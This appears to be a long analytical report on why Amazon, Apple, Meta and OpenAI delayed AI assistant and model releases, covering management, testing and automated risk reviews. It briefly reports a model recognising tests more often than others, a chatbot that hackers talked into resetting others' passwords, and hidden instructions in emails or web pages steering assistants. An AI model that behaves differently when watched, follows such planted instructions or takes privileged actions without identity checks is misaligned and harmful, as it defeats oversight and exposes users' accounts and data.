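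Eric left in July 2021, sixteen months before ChatGPT's release, as Goldman notes. The account therefore helps explain why Amazon did not build a leading chatbot first, but it is not evidence about what went wrong after the 2023 demonstration, except on labelling. One of Goldman's sources made a similar complaint about the later project, saying that Amazon insisted on using its own labelling staff, who were still too slow after a year to supply enough good data.

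Eric's story describes both too much central control and too little. *AI at Amazon*, a Surfing Complexity blog post about how organisations fail, points out that staff waited for distant managers to grant access while separate teams duplicated one another's work. Eric's group spent weeks trying to share its training system with a team in Amazon's cloud business, but each ended up building its own. Removing approvals would have helped with the waiting but not with the duplication.

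### Alexa+ in use

Amazon changed its management before and after the launch. Panos Panay replaced Limp in 2023. In *Amazon's Panos Panay on the long road to Alexa's AI overhaul* (Patel, 2025), he discussed the cultural and structural changes behind Alexa+, including more collaboration across the company. In December 2025 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, announced that Prasad would leave at the end of the year (Goldman, 2025, *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad*). Peter DeSantis, a longtime executive in the cloud business, took charge of a new organisation for AI models, custom chips and quantum computing, and Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher, became head of its work on frontier models.

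Jassy attributed the change to the advantages of designing models, chips and cloud software together, and did not blame Prasad for the delays. Having one executive in charge of both models and chips could make disputes over computing power easier to settle. Because DeSantis came from the cloud business, it could also strengthen the priority given to cloud products, which former Alexa staff had complained about.

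Alexa+ was uneven at first. The commentator Siegler quotes an early user who tried one task a dozen times without a consistent response. After weeks of hearing the new voice, the same user heard the old Alexa apologise that something had gone wrong. Siegler argues that Amazon should not have released Alexa+ under that name until it could replace the original. By July 2025, Del Rey's review (2025) carried the headline *Is a ‘pretty good’ Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback*.

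Rausch said that by February 2026 tens of millions of people were using Alexa+ and having two to three times as many conversations as with the old version. Newsbeast's *Amazon Alexa+*, a Greek report, also says that Amazon had begun upgrading some Prime members automatically. After some of them complained, Amazon let them return to the old Alexa with a voice command. The number of users is therefore weak evidence that people chose the new version. Rausch's later figure, that people listened to 25% more music after switching, is more useful because it compares the same people before and after.

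In October 2026 Amazon announced a much larger number for a different product, saying that more than 400 million customers had used Alexa for Shopping in the previous year. Modern Retail's *Amazon says more than 400M customers have used Alexa for Shopping* (2026) explains that this is a shopping assistant that Amazon called Rufus until May.

Alexa+ reached the general public in the United States more than three years after ChatGPT, but before Apple's rebuilt Siri. By October 2026 Amazon trusted it enough to announce a new line of tablets built around it, starting at $229 (Keith, 2026, *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets*).

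## Apple: Siri features announced before they worked

Like Amazon, Apple had to fit a language model into an assistant built for simple commands, Siri, and it too demonstrated the result long before customers could use it. It announced the new features in June 2024 and released them in September 2026, after turning to Google for help. Apple also advertised the features on television, so some people bought phones for software that did not yet work.

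### From the announcement to Siri AI

At its developers' conference on 10 June 2024, Apple presented Apple Intelligence, a set of generative AI features for its phones, tablets and computers. The most ambitious would let Siri search a user's messages and emails, take account of what was on the screen and carry out tasks inside apps. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Why Apple Still Hasn’t Cracked AI* (May 2025) describes the demonstration, in which a manager asked about her mother's travel plans and Siri assembled an answer from emails and texts.

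The iPhone 16 went on sale that September. Apple said it had built the phone "from the ground up" for Apple Intelligence, but the first features, including tools for rewriting text, came six weeks later, and the new Siri did not come at all. Apple still advertised it, in one case with a commercial in which the actor Bella Ramsey forgets a man's name at a party and Siri identifies him from a meeting months earlier.

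In March 2025 Apple postponed the Siri features to some time "in the coming year" and took the advertisement down, as Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* (2025) reported. At the conference that June, Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, said the work "needed more time to reach our high-quality bar", according to Fortune (2025). Apple then confirmed that customers would wait until 2026.

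In January 2026 Apple and Google announced an agreement to use Google's Gemini models for the new Siri. Apple presented the result, called Siri AI, on 8 June and let developers test it the same day (Apple, 2026). The public got it on 14 September, 27 months after Apple first announced the features. This release was a beta, or unfinished version, and worked only in English. Apple added more languages on 26 October. According to mobiFlip's *Apple* (2026), Siri AI was still a beta in November, and Apple had not said when the beta would end.

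When Apple presented Siri AI, it said it would not offer the assistant in China while working through regulatory requirements there. In the European Union, people can use Siri AI on Macs and the Vision Pro headset, but in early December they still could not use it on an iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch, as Actualidad iPhone's *Siri AI* reported from Spain.

### A version to demonstrate and a version to release

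Federighi explained the delay in a joint interview with two technology journalists in June 2025. He said Apple had planned two versions of Siri's architecture (Ulanoff, 2025, *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*). The first was working inside the company shortly before the 2024 conference, and Apple used it for the demonstration. He said Apple had "high confidence" at the time that it could release this version by December, or by spring at the latest.

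Engineers spent months getting the first version to work with more apps and to search better, but it never became reliable enough. In spring 2025 Apple decided to move to the second version, which used one design for the whole of Siri. Federighi denied that this meant starting again, describing the first version's architecture as roughly half of the second's.

Employees gave Bloomberg Businessweek a similar but less flattering explanation. Apple had split Siri in two, with old code for tasks such as setting alarms and new code for requests that needed personal data. Managers thought this was the quickest way to release the new features. Each feature might look good by itself, but problems appeared when engineers merged the code and tested the features together. "You fix one issue, and three more crop up," one employee said. Henderson and Clark's theory predicts this kind of failure in the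 connections between working parts.

In March 2025 Robby Walker, who ran the Siri team, told his staff that the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *Apple's Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes* (Willison, 2025). Someone who used them once a day would have met a failure every three to five days on average. Apple's demonstrations needed to work only once. They were videos of an early prototype, showing what the company expected Siri to do consistently later.

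Federighi's explanation leaves out Apple's language models, which were also weak. Before the 2024 conference, Apple was testing its own chatbot, and its internal data showed that ChatGPT was at least 25% more accurate on most types of query. A year later, some executives thought the Apple chatbot had caught up with recent versions of ChatGPT. Apple's decision to turn to Google suggests that they were too optimistic or that others at the company disagreed. By June 2026, Apple was describing Siri as "rebuilt from the ground up", which seems to contradict Federighi's earlier denial unless the plan had changed in between.

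### Caution about releasing, but not about advertising

Apple made a cautious decision when it held the features back in March 2025. Walker told his team that competitors might have launched them "in this state or worse". If he was right, some of the extra time was approval delay, but his claim is hard to check. Google announced that month that Gemini would replace its old Assistant, but that doesn't show how often Gemini failed at similar tasks. Amazon was having much the same trouble as Apple. An assistant that fails on up to a third of personal requests is well short of finished by most standards, so most of the delay was development delay.

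Apple was not at all cautious in advertising the features from September 2024. It evidently had a standard for releasing them, but it advertised them expecting that they would meet it. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Federighi tried a test version on his own phone weeks before the planned April release and was shocked to find that many of the features didn't work. That is hard to reconcile with his own account of months of steady improvement. If both are true, Federighi, who had the final say over Apple's software, was getting overly optimistic reports, and the marketing staff presumably were too.

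Apple also did not hold everything it released to a high standard. It switched off Apple Intelligence's summaries of news alerts after they produced false headlines, including one claiming that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murder, had shot himself. Its custom emoji generator could overheat phones. A company that was cautious about AI in general would probably have caught the problem with the summaries, because language models were by then well known to invent facts.

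Apple changed how it announces features. Federighi said in 2025 that Apple would not give a date for the new Siri until the second version was working well enough inside the company. In 2026, developers could try Siri AI on the day Apple presented it, and the public release followed 98 days later. Outsiders could therefore check Apple's claims before anyone bought a phone because of them.

### Who was responsible for Siri

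Responsibility for Siri had moved between executives several times before 2018, when Apple hired John Giannandrea from Google to bring its scattered AI work under one executive. Giannandrea reported to Tim Cook, then the chief executive, and took over Siri from Federighi. But Federighi still controlled the iPhone's operating system, which Siri runs on, so neither of them could deliver a new Siri alone. The Information, a technology news site, reported years of clashes between their groups, according to an April 2025 post quoted by Tsai, a software developer who blogs about Apple.

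Bloomberg Businessweek's sources also said that Apple invested late. Federighi did not see AI as a core part of phones and computers, and did not want to take people off Apple's yearly operating system updates. One executive said that Apple Intelligence "wasn't even an idea" before ChatGPT. Within a month of ChatGPT's release, Federighi had used generative AI to write code for a personal project, and he later demanded as many AI features as possible for the 2024 iPhone software. Giannandrea, who doubted that people wanted chatbots, did not push for a rival to ChatGPT, and some colleagues thought he never fought hard enough for money.

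Another executive blamed the way Apple plans products. The company likes to know what it is making before it spends much, but with AI "you really don't know what the product is until you've done the investment". The delay came from earlier decisions about staff and budgets, much as Christensen and Bower would expect. Nobody in this account was asking to release a finished assistant.

In early 2025 Apple's senior executives met without Cook to decide what to recommend to him about AI. PhoneArena's *Insider reveals what went down in Apple's ugly meeting* reports that they concluded, with Giannandrea in the room, that Apple had a leadership problem. 董's *秘密会议、高管出局、押注谷歌Gemini*, a Chinese account of the same meeting, adds that decision-making was scattered and responsibilities were unclear. Mike Rockwell, who had led the development of the Vision Pro, volunteered to take over. About a decade earlier,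 he had drawn up a five-year plan to overhaul Siri, but Apple's leaders had shown no interest.

Rockwell wanted to run all of Apple's AI and report to Cook. Federighi insisted that Rockwell run only Siri and report to him, and Federighi won. Giannandrea lost Siri and robotics that spring, kept AI research for a while and left the company in 2026. Amar Subramanya, who had worked at Google and Microsoft, took over models and research, also under Federighi. This gave control of Siri, the models and the operating system to one executive, whom colleagues had accused of taking AI seriously too late.

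These accounts of the meeting all come from one newsletter by Mark Gurman of Bloomberg, so they can't confirm one another. Gurman's sources are anonymous, and some of them probably took part in the argument. Giannandrea, who lost the argument, might well describe it differently. He told colleagues that much of the blame belonged to the marketing teams that had promoted unfinished features. But The Information reported separately on the clashes, and both its reporting and the reorganisation support the main point, that Apple's leaders thought divided responsibility was part of the problem.

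The new arrangement may not last. John Ternus has since succeeded Cook, and *Ternus Reportedly Urges Federighi to Accelerate Apple's AI Plans* (Levytam, 2026) reports that he pressed Federighi in a private meeting for a more ambitious AI plan. By then, Rockwell was considering his future.

### How much privacy explains

Ulanoff suspected that Apple's protection of its customers' privacy had caused the delay, but called the theory guesswork. Apple prefers to process personal data on the device, which has less computing power than a data centre, and it restricts what its researchers may see. Neither Federighi nor Cook mentioned privacy when explaining the delay. Cook told investors in May 2025 that the work was taking longer than expected and that there was "not a lot of other reason for it".

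Privacy protections slowed Apple's research. Its staff had less access to customer data than researchers at Google, Meta or OpenAI, and Apple let websites opt out of having their text used for training, which many did. Its researchers therefore relied more on licensed and synthetic data. A person familiar with the work complained of "a thousand noes for everything". Eric's team at Amazon had faced similar obstacles.

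Privacy does not appear to have been the main obstacle, because Apple kept its privacy design and changed the models and the management. Weak training data doesn't explain why features broke when engineers merged their code, or why Apple advertised them. Apple also didn't have to process every request on the device, because it already had Private Cloud Compute, which handles heavier requests on servers without storing the user's data or showing it to Apple. Siri AI uses the same system.

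### The dispute over Siri in Europe

Privacy matters more in Europe, where Apple is withholding a product it already offers elsewhere. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Apple to give competitors access to certain iPhone and iPad functions that its own services use. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple argued that regulators' reading of the law would force it to let any AI assistant read messages, make purchases and control other apps without proper safeguards. Apple had designed an intermediary to give rival assistants safer access and wanted 18 months to introduce it, with Siri AI available from the start, but the European Commission refused.

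*Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) pointed out that the Commission has published a rather different account. Cook and the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, held talks on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*), but five months later there was still no date.

Apple's security concern is reasonable. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and an assistant that follows them could send out private data. Apple also has a commercial reason to resist giving rival assistants the same access as Siri, since they might win over its customers. The law allows Apple to release Siri AI on European iPhones if it gives competitors that access now, though this is an unattractive option for Apple. Regulators and Apple both contributed to the European delay, which is a clearer case of approval delay than the 2025 postponement because the assistant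 already runs on iPhones in other countries.

### What Apple gained and lost

The easiest cost to measure came from the advertisements. Customers sued in March 2025, and an American advertising watchdog concluded that Apple had falsely suggested the new Siri was "available now", according to CTV News. In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million without admitting wrongdoing, subject to a judge's approval. The settlement covers about 36 million devices, or about $7 each, although The Next Web put the payment for each eligible device at between $25 and $95. Payments that large are possible only if most owners don't claim. Apple could easily afford the settlement, since Google pays it about that much every five days to be the default search engine in its browser. Apple would have owed nothing if it had taken just as long to release the features but hadn't advertised them.

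Apple may also have delayed some hardware until Siri AI was ready. It began selling HomeView, a device for entertainment and home control, on 13 November 2026, two months after Siri AI came out. That order would make sense if HomeView depended on the new assistant, but the dates alone don't prove that Apple held it back.

Apple spent less than its rivals on the specialised chips that train AI models. Its finance chief at the time, Luca Maestri, preferred to buy them slowly, as Apple usually does with technology it isn't sure about. This saved money at first, but Amazon and Microsoft bought much of the supply, and Apple's models took longer to train.

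The agreement with Google reduced the harm from that decision, much as OpenAI's models had helped Microsoft. Siri AI came out eight months after the agreement, although the engineering may have begun earlier. But Apple now relies on a company that makes competing phones, and it is not entirely clear how heavily. Clubic's *Apple a failli rater le virage de l'IA*, another summary of Gurman's newsletter, reports that Google's technology replaced both Siri's models and its cloud servers. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) says Apple uses Gemini to train Siri's models. Apple's announcement of Siri AI refers only to "Apple Foundation Models" and does not mention Google. In 2024, Giannandrea had argued for using Gemini to answer requests that Siri couldn't handle, but Apple chose ChatGPT.

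Early reviews of Siri AI were fairly good. Engadget found that it could answer complex questions, and its earlier *iOS 27 preview* called the assistant "practical but plain". The reviewer had to use Apple's Mail app instead of Gmail before Siri could find delivery messages. MacStories thought the approach suited Apple but noted many flaws. Apple did not give all developers a preview of the tools for connecting their apps to Siri AI until November 2026, and it will accept the resulting apps from spring 2027, according to *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*. So part of what Apple demonstrated in 2024 still works mainly in its own apps.

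The product is therefore better than the one Apple refused to release in 2025, but it is still a beta, and Mac users have to opt in. Apple could perhaps have offered the earlier version to volunteers, as with Alexa's chat feature. A small trial limited to searching messages, without permission to send or buy anything, would have done little harm when it failed and would have shown Apple which requests people made. The delay may also matter more for the AI agent Apple is developing next. Chawake (2026), in *Apple’s AI agent may arrive too late as rivals race ahead*, warns that Apple's slow release cycle could leave Siri behind again.

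## Meta: late models, reorganisations and automated risk reviews

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had a faster release cycle than Apple and was less reluctant than Google to let outsiders try a language model. On 15 November 2022, fifteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it put its model Galactica online for anyone to try. Meta had trained Galactica on 48 million scientific papers and other academic texts, and presented it as a tool for summarising research, solving equations and writing encyclopaedia articles. Users soon found that it also made up references and wrote confident-sounding articles about things that had never happened, such as the history of bears in space. Meta took the demonstration down on 17 November.

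ChatGPT also invented facts, but OpenAI left it online. The audience probably explains part of the difference. Meta offered Galactica to scientists, who check references and have good reason to object to false ones, while OpenAI offered ChatGPT for general conversation. Meta withdrew Galactica only after public criticism, whereas a strict review would have stopped it before release.

### Llama, the models Meta gave away

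Meta announced its first Llama language model in February 2023. It shared the weights with approved researchers, and someone leaked them within about two weeks. Meta released later versions, including Llama 2 in mid-2023 and Llama 3 in April 2024, in the least cautious way, by letting almost anyone download them.

Meta was still behind in April 2023, when one of its top executives called the company a laggard that needed to "invest heavily", as Prakash (2023) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg has spent billions on A.I*. By late 2024 thousands of companies, including Goldman Sachs and AT&T, were using Llama for free. Fortune (2024) quoted Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, who found giving the model away "hard to justify" in purely economic terms. Arrow's argument about existing profits at least explains why doing so cost Meta little. Meta earns its money from advertising, so a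 free model displaced none of its revenue, and it may have hurt companies that sold theirs.

Llama 4 followed in April 2025 and was widely considered a disappointment. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Meta later admitted using special, unreleased versions of the model to raise some of the published test scores. At Meta's AI conference that month, voice features were not ready and many developers left underwhelmed, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *In pursuit of godlike technology, Mark Zuckerberg amps up the AI race*.

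Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, explained the failure in a July 2026 interview, *Meta's Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026). An AI lab normally has some people improving the current model while others explore different methods for later ones. Meta put everything into Llama 3, including the ideas meant for later models, and "unwittingly killed the pipeline". When work on Llama 4 began, rivals were ahead on reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps before answering, and on mixture of experts, a design that makes a model cheaper to run by using only part of it for each piece of text.

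The release dates support Bosworth's account of reasoning models. OpenAI released its first in September 2024, and Meta released its first 19 months later. His account is convenient in that it blames a gap nobody noticed rather than a decision by any particular executive. But he also conceded that Meta hadn't been focused enough on AI to see the problem, an awkward admission for a chief technology officer. If he is right, the delay was entirely in development, and it began while Llama 3 was making Meta look successful.

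### A small lab inside a large company

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, demoted the head of generative AI and looked outside the company for help. That April he called Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. The call lasted about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent him a long memo, according to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026). Wang advised him to rely on a few exceptional researchers and to be willing to start over.

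In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, and Wang became Meta's first chief AI officer. He had never led the training of a frontier model. Zuckerberg put him in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and the two recruited researchers from rivals with pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

The models came from TBD Lab (for "to be determined"), a much smaller group within the division. Two people told Tan (2025) that Zuckerberg wanted to keep the lab away from the company's bureaucracy (*Meta's new AI superstars are chafing against the rest of the company*). Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* reports that the lab had about 100 researchers, who worked near his office in an area that required special badges.

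Meta kept reorganising the staff around this group:

- In August 2025 it reshuffled its AI teams again, less than two months after creating the new division.
- In October it cut about 600 AI jobs in research, infrastructure and product teams, but none in TBD Lab, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Lays Off 600 Employees in AI Division*.
- In January 2026 Zuckerberg set up Meta Compute, an infrastructure group that reports to him and not to Wang.
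- In March Meta created an applied AI engineering group under Maher Saba, who reports to Bosworth.
- In May it laid off about a tenth of its workforce and moved some 7,000 people into AI teams.

Zuckerberg later told staff that the restructuring hadn't been as "clean" as it could have been and that executives had misjudged the timing, according to a Reuters report cited in The Decoder's *Meta's AI agent push is moving slower than Zuckerberg planned*. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner, had left in November 2025 rather than report to Wang.

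A separate team can avoid the company's committees more easily than it can avoid using the company's old code. According to Ars Technica's sources, TBD Lab tried to write entirely new software for training models but ran into difficulties, and its first model used some code and data from Llama 4. Meta said it had rebuilt its methods "from the ground up" in nine months and could match a Llama 4 model with less than a tenth of the computing power. Both accounts may be right if the team changed the model's design and training but kept some of the older tools.

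### Avocado becomes Muse Spark

Meta planned to present the lab's first model, code-named Avocado, in the first quarter of 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Dir.bg's *Зукърбърг вече е в конфликт с новия AI-шеф на Meta* summarises in Bulgarian. Meta then postponed it until at least May. Outlook Business' *Meta Delays Avocado AI Model Launch to May Amid Performance Lag*, drawing on the New York Times, attributes the delay to internal tests in which the model trailed the latest systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at reasoning, coding and writing. Avocado was better than Llama 4, but executives considered licensing a competitor's model for some products in the meantime.

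Meta released Avocado as Muse Spark on 8 April, eight days after the end of the first quarter and more than three weeks before the revised date. Either the engineers improved it faster than expected or Meta's leaders accepted a weaker model than they had wanted. Meta's own test results fit both explanations. Muse Spark scored 89.5% on a set of doctoral-level science questions, behind the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which scored between 92.7% and 94.3%. It led on a difficult health test, but Meta acknowledged that it was weak at coding and long tasks. A former employee told Ars Technica that Wang and Zuckerberg had "set a pretty low bar" for it.

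Meta reportedly postponed the model because other companies had better ones, even though it beat Meta's own previous model. This was a development delay, measured against a standard that Meta had chosen, and a company less concerned about another embarrassment might have released the model sooner.

Meta released Muse Spark despite a worrying safety result. Apollo Research, which had also assessed Gemini 3, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model the firm had observed. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than with real users, which makes its good results less reassuring. Meta investigated, found early evidence that this affected the model's behaviour in a small subset of tests, and decided that it was "not a blocking concern for release". That may have been a sound judgement about a fairly weak model. Meta also reported that Muse Spark refused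 98% of requests in one test of whether it would help with biological weapons.

Meta did become more cautious in one way. It did not publish Muse Spark's weights, and at first offered the model only in its own products and to selected partners. This meant it could correct or withdraw the model, which it could not do with Llama once the weights were public. Meta also had commercial reasons to keep Muse Spark closed, and said it hoped to publish the weights of future versions.

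Meta then released new models quickly. It released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July and launched Muse, an app that carries out personal tasks, in the United States on 8 September. People downloaded the app 2.5 million times in about two weeks. On 12 October, Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, which it offered only to subscribers to its coding service. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) claims leading results on personal and professional tasks that a model carries out by itself. It also compares scores on the kinds of task Meta had concentrated on in post-training with scores on other kinds. Muse Wonder Full did better on the other kinds than Muse Spark 1.3's results would predict. After the dispute over Llama 4's scores, this comparison is more useful than another table of familiar tests, although Meta chose the tasks.

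Muse Wonder came six months after Muse Spark, whereas Llama 4 came a year after Llama 3. The new lab evidently sped up development, but only with enormous spending. Meta expects to invest $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and equipment, up from $72.2 billion in 2025.

### Who decides what the models are for

Zuckerberg approved much of this spending before he had evidence that it would work. In the interview *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), he said of the discussions in late 2025, "We haven't seen the models yet." Susan Li, the finance chief, repeatedly warned Wang that a bad model would be "really, really bad" for Meta. Apple's managers wanted to know what a product was before spending much on it, and Apple's models suffered. Zuckerberg could take the risk of spending first because he controls most of the shareholder votes.

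The Financial Times reported that Wang had privately called Zuckerberg's close involvement "suffocating" and complained that it slowed the team down, according to NDTV. This account is second-hand. The two men appeared on good terms in the October 2026 interview, but they were promoting a new model at the time.

The conflict over the purpose of the models is better documented. In autumn 2025 Bosworth and Chris Cox, the head of product, wanted Wang's team to train the next model on Instagram and Facebook data to improve the company's feeds and advertising. Wang wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google first, even if products had to wait, as Storyboard18's *Tensions rise inside Meta's AI push as Mark Zuckerberg, Alexndr Wang clash* (2026) describes. The argument was also about money. Slashdot's *Meta's New AI Superstars Are Chafing Against the Rest of the Company* (2025) repeats a New York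 Times report that Meta had asked Bosworth to cut $2 billion from the proposed budget for virtual reality and smart glasses to pay for Wang's team. Meta disputed this.

Christensen and Bower would expect the advertising business to win such an argument, because its customers bring in the revenue. In August 2025, analysts told Fortune (2025) that shareholders also mainly wanted products that would keep people engaged and sell more advertisements. Wang still got the money and freedom to build a general model first. But Saba's group gave Bosworth a larger part in the work from March 2026, and Meta put Muse Spark into its own apps before most outsiders could use it. Zuckerberg seems to have backed each side in turn, which may help explain the repeated reorganisations.

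The staff behind Vibes, Meta's feed of AI-made videos, were unhappy about its rushed launch, according to Dir.bg. OpenAI was promoting its own video product, Sora, at the time.

### Automating risk reviews

Meta tests new models under its safety framework, but routine changes to its apps go through a different process. The company has had an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, since 2012, and current and former employees say the agreement requires it to review products for privacy risks. For years its reviewers also asked whether a new feature might harm children or spread false or violent content, and a product team couldn't launch a change to billions of users until the reviewers had approved it.

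*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, May 2025) described internal documents setting out a plan to automate up to 90% of these assessments. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and, in most cases, immediately receives a decision that identifies the risks and lists what the team must do about them. The team makes the required changes and confirms this before launch. People no longer review projects by default, but they do so if a project involves new risks or the team asks for their advice. Meta also audits automated decisions on projects that nobody has reviewed.

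The rollout began in spring 2025. Meta's Irish headquarters continued to make decisions about products and data in the European Union, so human review may have remained more common for European users.

Former employees objected mainly to the role of the product teams. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most engineers and product managers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger added that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A former executive expected more launches with less scrutiny, and therefore more harm. Another former employee called the plan almost self-defeating, because outsiders examine every new Meta product and regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously.

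Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told the IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He said people write the rules in advance, for instance on when a new product has to delete users' data, and the system applies them. Anything the system flags, or that the rules don't cover, goes to a person. Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, and said the process would cover privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security from the start.

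Both sides could be describing the same system. Written rules work well for known risks, and automating them avoids the mistakes people make when they are tired or forgetful. But the rules use only the questionnaire answers, which come from people who want to launch. If those people don't recognise a risk as new, they may not mention it, and nobody sends the project to an expert. A bad rule also leads to the same mistake for every team, whereas human reviewers' mistakes vary somewhat. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, thought Meta needed more automation to be both fast and thorough, provided that people checked the results.

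A large enough audit can catch some of these mistakes. Suppose Meta automates 27,000 reviews a year and one in a thousand, or 27 in total, misses a serious risk. A random audit of 300 decisions would have a 26% chance of including at least one of the 27, while an audit of 3,000 would have a 95% chance, though the auditors would still have to recognise the missed risk.

### Speed and missed harms since 2025

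Automation should make routine launches faster, but it might slow down the difficult ones. By the queueing formula used earlier for a central review group, a team that can handle 100 proposals a week and receives 90 would take half a working day on average to reach a decision. If software takes over 90% of the proposals, 9 a week remain. With the same staff, each would take less than half an hour on average. But if the company cuts the team until it can handle only 10 a week, each would take a week on average, ten times as long as before automation.

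In October 2025 Meta laid off more than 100 people from its privacy and risk teams, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of product compliance and privacy, told them that Meta needed fewer roles because of automation. New or risky projects may now wait longer for review, depending on how many reviewers remain, which Meta has not disclosed.

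In March 2026 Protti published *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, which says the new process finds risks earlier and more accurately but gives no figures for speed or errors. Protti wrote that Meta carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year, that AI usually "is doing a first pass", and that experts check its work and concentrate on new and serious problems. The software also looks for problems while engineers are still writing code, when they are easiest to fix. He wrote that the aim was for manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default", which is close to what the leaked documents had described.

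The most serious known failure since then involved an AI customer support tool that Meta introduced in March 2026 to help people who had lost access to their accounts. In May, hackers discovered that they could change the password of somebody else's Instagram account by asking the chatbot to do it. The attack affected about 34,000 accounts, and hackers got into 20,000 of them, according to internal documents seen by Isaac and Tan for *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026). The hackers used a dormant account from Barack Obama's White House to post political messages. Meta blamed failed internal checks rather than the AI agent, fixed the fault and paused one experiment, but left its other AI support tools running.

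Meta's checks missed a basic fault, but no public evidence shows how Meta reviewed the tool, so it is unclear whether automated reviews were to blame. A human reviewer could have checked whether the chatbot confirmed a person's identity before changing a password, and a written rule could have required the same check. Written rules should work best on familiar risks like this one. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls" (*High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*).

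Human approval had also failed at Meta. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that legal, policy and engineering staff had approved internal guidelines allowing the company's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. A system that applied those guidelines automatically would have repeated the error.

Meta has published error figures for a separate programme, which uses AI to decide what posts to remove. A spokesperson said that in tests the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and caught 10% more violations, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Employees complained that the systems missed nuance, especially in languages other than English. Even if Meta's figures are right, they don't show how well its automated risk reviews work, because judging an existing post is easier than predicting how people will misuse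 a feature that doesn't exist yet. To test the risk reviews, Meta could give a random sample of projects to both the automated system and independent experts, then publish how often each missed a problem that appeared after launch.

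## OpenAI: testing and speed as a small lab grew large

OpenAI grew from about 100 employees to roughly 4,000 in seven years, and by most accounts it spent less time testing each new model as it grew. This suggests that size alone does not make companies slow.

OpenAI had around 100 staff in March 2019, by its own account (OpenAI, 2019). In January 2023 it had around 300 according to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), or 375 according to Altman, as cited by Observer. LinkedIn listed more than 2,000 employees by mid-2024. *OpenAI*, an organisation chart by Palazzolo and Muppidi for the news site The Information, gave roughly 4,000 in January 2026.

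The number of users grew much faster. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users in January 2023, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023). By that November it had 100 million weekly users, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside OpenAI* notes, and by April 2025 it had 500 million.

| Release | Staff around then | Users around then | Reported time for testing or staging |
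|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | 100 | No consumer product | Nine months from the first version to the full one |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 300 to 375 | 1 million within five days | A few months of trials of earlier versions |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 300 to 375 | 100 million | Six months, including further development |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Over 2,000 | Over 100 million a week | One week for tests of catastrophic risks |
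| o3, April 2025 | Over 2,000 | 500 million a week | Less than a week for some testers |

The times in the last column measure different things, so the fall from nine months to a week exaggerates the change.

### GPT-2, released in stages

In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. The company called this decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was the right one.

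In May, OpenAI published a version about three times as large as the first and gave the two largest versions to partners studying the risks. It released a bigger version to the public in August and the full model in November.

The partners used the time to study GPT-2's risks. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the next largest 6.72 and the medium-sized one 6.07. The small difference between the two largest models made OpenAI more willing to release the full one. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but thought this too unreliable to use alone.

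OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse over the nine months, but the public had only the smaller versions for most of that time, so this doesn't show that withholding the full model was a false rejection. A better reason to doubt the value of the delay is that others could build the model themselves. By August, OpenAI knew of five groups that had reproduced the full version, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter article. Two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling also reproduced it that month. OpenAI had expected others to do this, and said it wanted to give researchers time to discuss the risks before copies appeared.

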